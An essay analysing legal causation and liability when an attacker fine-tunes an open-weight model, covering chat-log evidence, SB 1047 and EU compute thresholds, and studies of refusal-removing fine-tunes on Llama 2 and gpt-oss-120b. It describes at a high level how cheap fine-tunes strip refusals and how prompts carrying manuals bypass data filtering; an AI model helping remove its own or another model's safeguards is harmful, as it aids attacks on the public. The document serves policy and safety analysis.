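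Chat logs are the most obvious place to start because they show what the attacker asked, what he already knew and where he was stuck. Hong and colleagues' transcripts showed that models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got DNA sequences wrong. If all the advice in an attacker's log on the hardest step was bad and he solved it anyway, the model probably wasn't the reason he solved it.

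A model's refusals can be especially useful evidence. If the model refused to answer and the attacker found the same information on a website twenty minutes later, the chat log and his browser history show what he could do without its help. The same records support the victims' case if he searched for three weeks, found nothing and then tricked the model into answering.

The length of a log is much weaker evidence that the model helped, since the heaviest users in Active Site's trial were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The attacker's own opinion is also unreliable. In the computer study, Zhang and colleagues found that models greatly increased how often people corrected major errors, yet only 12% of users rated spotting errors as the most useful help. A court should therefore look closely at any point where the model caught a mistake that would have ruined the attack.

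Failed earlier attempts can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the 5% success rate without a model is an average over two groups. One in ten people would succeed half the time, and the other nine never would. Someone who has failed three times is almost certainly in the second group, and his chance of succeeding on a fourth try without the model is about 0.7%. If the model helps only people in that group, the minimum probability of causation rises from 71% to about 95%. The company can reply that people learn from failure, and notes showing that he was getting closer each time would support that reply.

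Manuals the attacker owned could be evidence for either side. If he had worked through one, corrected its errors in the margins and completed most of the steps before he downloaded the model, he probably didn't need the model much. The computer study offers some support for this, because novices who had the key paper did no better with models than without them. But if he had owned the manual for three years and made no progress, that is good evidence that the manual was not enough.

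With an open-weight model, much of this evidence may exist only on the attacker's computer. Experts can rerun the weights to see how the model tends to answer, but they can't recover the questions he asked. If he wiped the disk, the victims may have little except averages to rely on. They would argue that his attack resembled the computer study, with its ratio of 3.4, and the company would argue that it resembled the laboratory trial, with its ratio of about 1.4.

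## What the cost of a fine-tune says about who supplied the help

People usually rent the computers they use for fine-tuning, so a billing record may survive even if the attacker wipes his disk. In the hypothetical case of the $100 million model, the bill was $1,000, or 0.001% of what the company had spent on training. The victims can argue that the attacker must have relied on an existing model for help, since nobody can train one of that size for $1,000.

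The same reasoning would help the company if the attacker had spent $100 million on his own training run, because he could have built a comparable model from scratch and the company's weights would have mattered much less. Somewhere between $1,000 and $100 million, responsibility would pass from the original developer to the fine-tuner. In 2024, California's legislators tried several ways to set that threshold.

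### How much a small bill proves

At one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, $1,000 buys 10²¹ operations. If the attacker had used them to train a new model, with the same 17 tokens of text per weight as the base model, the new model would have had about 3 billion weights instead of a trillion. Anyone can download better models of that size for free, so he would have wasted his money.

But the bill doesn't show how much he could have spent. A millionaire might also pay $1,000 if the job required no more. The company's weights were essential only if he could afford the job with them but not without them. The table is based on the assumption that he had no other base model to start from, so without the weights he would have had to pay for the $100 million run as well as his own.

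| Cost of the fine-tune | Budgets for which the company's weights were essential |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 to about $100 million |
| $10 million | $10 million to $110 million |
| $30 million | $30 million to $130 million |
| $100 million | $100 million to $200 million |

An attacker who spent $1,000 on a fine-tune would have needed 100,000 times as much without the company's weights, while one who spent $100 million would have needed only twice as much. The more an attacker spends on the fine-tune, the less likely it is that they depended on the company. But an attacker who had $150 million and spent $100 million of it on a fine-tune still depended on the company, because working without the weights would have cost $200 million.

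Skill matters as well as money. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the researchers' employer, OpenAI. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who had a seven-figure computing budget but could not have trained such a model from scratch. OpenAI has said that the training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Some attackers with seven-figure budgets could afford that. An attacker could therefore spend as much on the fine-tune as OpenAI spent on computing for the original, and still depend on the base model because he didn't know how to build one.

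A small fine-tuning bill also shows only that the attacker needed some base model, not this company's in particular. Downloading and fine-tuning a rival's weights would have cost him about the same.

### From every derivative to a quarter of the computing

In the early drafts of SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible for every derivative of its model. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on one of those drafts, explains that someone who only modified an existing model had no duties.

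This left a loophole, described in *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum. A company could take an existing model, train it for ten times as long and call the result a derivative. The original developer would then have been responsible for a model on which somebody else had done about 90% of the computing.

The post proposed that a model would stop being a derivative if the fine-tuner used more than 25% of the computing that went into the original, or spent more than 25% of the original's cost on improving it. The spending limit was meant to cover fine-tuners who bought better data instead of more computing, though the post conceded that it might be hard to enforce. The post also suggested that developers might only have to test for smaller modifications, of perhaps 2%, arguing that a developer who could rule out danger at 2% could usually rule it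 out at 25%.

In June 2024 Senator Wiener amended SB 1047 to set a threshold for fine-tuning at 25% of the computing used to train the original model, but set no threshold for spending. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a report by MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws, presents the change as a response to a sticking point in the debate. Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that he had suggested essentially the same fix. If a fine-tuner adds less than a quarter, he told developers, "you did most of the work, so you still bear the consequences". If the fine-tuner adds more, the model becomes the fine-tuner's responsibility.

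That reason supports having some limit, but not 25% in particular. The original developer has done 80% of the total computing after a fine-tune of exactly that size, and would still have done more than half after a fine-tune of 90%. Doing most of the work is also not enough to make somebody responsible. A carmaker, for example, does nearly all the work on a car that somebody later drives into a crowd. Mowshowitz's rule is more convincing as a way of deciding who must take precautions, which was its purpose in the bill.

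### A fixed number of operations, then a price

By 18 June the drafters had replaced the percentage with a fixed number. A fine-tune that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would count as a new covered model, and responsibility for it would pass to the fine-tuner. This threshold was close to the old one for the smallest base models the bill covered, but it was a smaller share of the training compute for larger base models.

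| Operations used to train the base model | 3 × 10²⁵ as a share of them |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 30% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 10% |
| 10²⁷ | 3% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.3% |

With a base model trained using 10²⁷ operations, the fine-tuner would have become responsible after adding only 3% more computing, although the original developer had done nearly all the work. Mowshowitz's reason for the 25% rule therefore doesn't fit the rule that replaced it. A fixed number is easier to apply, though, because the fine-tuner doesn't need to know how much computing the original developer used.

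The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that the fine-tuning threshold was too high even for the smallest covered models. The original developer had to guarantee the safety of fine-tunes that used up to almost a third as much computing as its own run, and the committee doubted that anybody could do this. It cited leaked figures, which it called not entirely reliable, that GPT-4 had learned from 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had said that its models began to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million tokens of original training. The committee responded by letting a state agency adjust the thresholds from 2027.

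In August the drafters added a minimum cost. Calvin explains that a person who fine-tuned a covered model with less than $10 million of computing was not a "developer" and had no obligations, and that no agency could change this. Each person's computing counted separately, so someone who fine-tuned a model a little further would not have earlier fine-tuners' computing added to their own total. He expected courts to handle cases where people split up a run to stay under the limit.

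To become responsible, a fine-tuner had to pass two limits, 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. At one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $30 million, so the operations limit would have decided most cases. Mowshowitz expected computing to become so cheap by January 2027 that the $10 million limit would matter more. If the price fell to ten cents per 10¹⁸ operations, $10 million would buy 10²⁶ operations. A fine-tuner could then have used as much computing as the original run of the $100 million model, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result.

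### The $1,000 fine-tune in the final text

According to Mowshowitz's guide to the nearly final bill, the original developer remains responsible for fine-tunes that cost less than $10 million. If so, the company in the hypothetical case would have had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from the attacker's version of its model.

The text the California Legislature passed does not clearly achieve this. Section 22602(f)(3) defined one kind of "covered model derivative" as a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. On a literal reading, the $1,000 fine-tune was too cheap to be a derivative. It was also far too small to be a new covered model, so it would have belonged to neither category.

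The literal reading gives absurd results. At one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, it would include only fine-tunes that cost between $10 million and $30 million. Once 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost less than $10 million, no fine-tune could meet both conditions.

The minimum price in this definition was probably a drafting mistake. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in June didn't have one. The drafters seem to have copied the wording from the definition of a covered model, where a minimum price made sense.

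The state's lawyers could have argued that "the cost of which" referred to the limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, not to the fine-tune. They could also have pointed to the developer's duty to test for the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. And even if the fine-tune fit no legal category, the original model might itself have "materially enabled" the attack. A company facing a penalty would have replied that it was entitled to rely on the words the legislature had chosen. No court had to decide the question, because the bill was vetoed.

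### The European Union's one-third guideline

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document the model and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce their models' risks. The act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rule.

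The European Commission considers whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful models and a third of 10²³ for others. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, not knowing the figure therefore lowers the limit from a third of the original compute to a thirtieth.

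| Rule | Line for a base model of 10²⁶ operations | Line for a base model of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early June 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| SB 1047, from 18 June 2024 (before the added price) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| European Commission, 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |

The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed number because training a larger model on the same text takes more computing. Under California's fixed number, somebody fine-tuning a model with one trillion weights would have become responsible after 5 trillion tokens, or after only 500 billion if the model had ten trillion weights.

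The Commission also reasons that the original provider of one of the most powerful models can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit will change the risk. This reason doesn't depend on who did most of the work, and it supports using the cost ratio better than Mowshowitz's does, because a developer can try a cheap fine-tune itself before releasing the model's weights. A hundred fine-tunes at $1,000 each would cost the company $100,000, or 0.1% of what it spent on training, while a single one at the European limit would cost $33 million. A hundred trials would not cover every set of manuals an attacker might use, but they would show the company how easily he could remove its model's refusals.

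The ratio is therefore more useful for deciding whether the company was careless than whether its model made a difference. If an attacker could do something for $1,000, a careful developer should usually have expected somebody to try it.

The guidelines don't bind courts, but they will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's page introducing them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's power to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU had amended the act in July 2026, but the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments, *EU AI Act News* (2026), mentions no change to the treatment of modified models.

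The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present and may change its approach. The attacker's $1,000 run was more than 25,000 times too small to reach the limit. His victims would get no compensation under the guideline in any case, because it only determines who must document a model and manage its risks.

### What the price of computing leaves out

The cost of a fine-tune measures how much computation someone paid for, which can be very different from how much the model learned. Suppose a government spends ten years and $50 million on a secret weapons programme, and an attacker steals the 300 pages of notes, about 150,000 tokens, that record what worked. Training a trillion-weight model on them three times takes 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations and costs $2.70. If no other model contains that knowledge, the fine-tune could still be what makes the attack possible.

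The spending limit in *Thoughts on SB 1047* would work better here if the attacker had bought the notes, but not if he had stolen them. A limit based on computing can also err in the other direction, since someone who spent $30 million training a model on poetry would take over responsibility for it despite adding nothing useful to an attacker.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to judge how much a modification changed a model. Researchers can compare the two versions' capabilities and answers directly, or they can use indirect measures such as the amount of computing and data. A regulator has good reason to prefer the amount of computing, because a fine-tuner can estimate it before starting. A court judging a past attack should prefer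 the direct comparison if the attacker's weights still exist, since experts can run both versions on the tasks involved in the attack.

### When the model and the manuals each fail alone

The company may say that the attacker's manuals supplied the dangerous knowledge, while the victims say that the model did, and both can be right. Suppose an attack has ten steps. The base model can explain the first nine but not the tenth, which appears only in one obscure manual. The attacker can't follow the manual's jargon by himself, so with only the manual he fails at the first step. The base model alone gets him through nine steps. After he fine-tunes the model on the manual, it explains all ten and he succeeds.

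The base model and the manual are both but-for causes of this attack. Neither was enough alone, unlike each of the two merged fires, so the company can't defeat the claim on causation by proving that the manual was essential.

When the contributions of the base model and the manuals are measured as changes in the attacker's chance of success, they can add up to more than the two contribute together. Suppose the attacker has a 1% chance of success with web search alone, 2% if he also has the manuals, 3% if he has the base model but not the manuals, and 12% if he has the base model fine-tuned on the manuals. Taking away the base model lowers his chance by 10 percentage points, to 2%, and taking away the manuals lowers it by 9 points, to 3%. These losses total 19 points, but the model and the manuals together raised his chance by only 11.

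Economists can divide such a total using the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds over all the orders in which the parts could arrive. If the base model comes first, it adds 2 points and the manuals then add 9. If the manuals come first, they add 1 point and the base model then adds 10. On average the base model adds 6 points and the manuals 5, so the base model's share is 55%, compared with 99.999% if the total were divided in proportion to training cost.

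A court does not have to use either figure. If it divides damages between the attacker and the company, it will probably look mainly at how blameworthy each was, which neither figure measures.

### A trial with four groups

Researchers could measure these contributions with a controlled trial. All participants would attempt the same harmless task with web search, and each of four groups would have one additional resource. The success rates in this table are invented.

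| Additional resource | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The manuals | 2% |
| The base model as released | 3% |
| The base model, fine-tuned on the manuals | 12% |
| A rival's base model, fine-tuned on the same manuals for the same price | 11% |

Comparing the fine-tune with the manuals shows the base model's contribution. On these figures, at least 83% of the successes with the fine-tune needed a model. Comparing the fine-tune with the unmodified base model shows the contribution of the fine-tuning, which at least 75% of the successes needed. The two percentages overlap because most of the successes needed both. Comparing the two fine-tunes shows how much it mattered that the attacker used this company's weights, but the figures show only that at least 8% of the successes needed them.

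To have an 80% chance of detecting the differences, the trial would need about 100 volunteers in each group for the comparison with the manuals and about 130 for the comparison with the unmodified model. Distinguishing 12% from 11% would require about 16,000 in each group, so neither side could realistically recruit enough volunteers to settle a small difference between rival models.

Two extra groups would make the results clearer. One would have the unmodified model and the manuals, because many models can read a document a user gives them. If that group also succeeded 12% of the time, the attacker's $1,000 bought him only convenience. The other group would have a version of the model that no longer refused requests but had not been trained on the manuals. Without this group, researchers could not tell whether the fine-tune added knowledge or released knowledge the company had already put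 in the model.

### Released knowledge and added knowledge

No study appears to have fully tested whether a fine-tuned model helps an attacker more than written manuals would, but several cover parts of the question. In *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access ...* (2023), an early study now mainly of historical interest, Gopal and colleagues asked hackathon participants to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The participants put their questions to Meta's Llama 2 and to a fine-tune of it that no longer turned down requests. The original usually refused, while the fine-tune gave some participants nearly all the key information. The fine-tune cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million for the original training.

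Critics objected that no group had used only the internet. The study could therefore show that the fine-tune answered questions the original model refused, but not that it gave anyone more information than a search engine would have. The study does support the victims of a cheap fine-tune on the narrower question of who supplied the help. If a fine-tune only stops a model from refusing, the knowledge in its answers came from the original developer's training run.

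The study of gpt-oss-120b is more careful and covers both kinds of fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues made one version that almost never refused, and another that they also trained to be as good as possible at biology. On one test about planning biological attacks, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored higher than human experts. The gap between those two scores may overstate what the fine-tuner contributed. Three rival open-weight models, which nobody had fine-tuned for the study, scored about the same as the biology version once the researchers got past their refusals, so ordinary training had evidently given them similar knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement across their tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability.

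Additional training didn't always help much. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it still fell short of them after researchers fine-tuned it on data built for that skill. The fine-tuned model also did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it scored one point higher. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this much fine-tuning had not brought the model to the "High" level of danger for biology or cybersecurity.

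OpenAI also compared the model with open-weight rivals and found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one rival already scored at or near its level. The fine-tuned version was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing on a set of outside tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals by not fine-tuning them in the same way, so the comparison lacks the fine-tuned rival from the four-group trial. Including it would probably have narrowed the gap and strengthened OpenAI's argument that releasing the model added little. However, the tests measured what models could answer in 2025, not what people could do with them.

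A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the base model. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss-120b's training, but the model did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed such material much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects and resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, far more than models with safeguards added at the end of training could withstand.

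Those 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the original training, fifty times the attacker's share in the hypothetical case. If the result held for larger models, a $1,000 fine-tune would not restore what the company had left out. This would weaken the company's defence that better safeguards would have made no difference because anyone could remove them cheaply. But a trillion-weight model may learn much more from each token than a model less than a hundredth of its size, so the result may not hold for the larger one.

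Filtering also has an important limit when an attacker owns manuals. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the question. An attacker with the right pages could skip the fine-tune, show the pages to the model and ask it to explain them.
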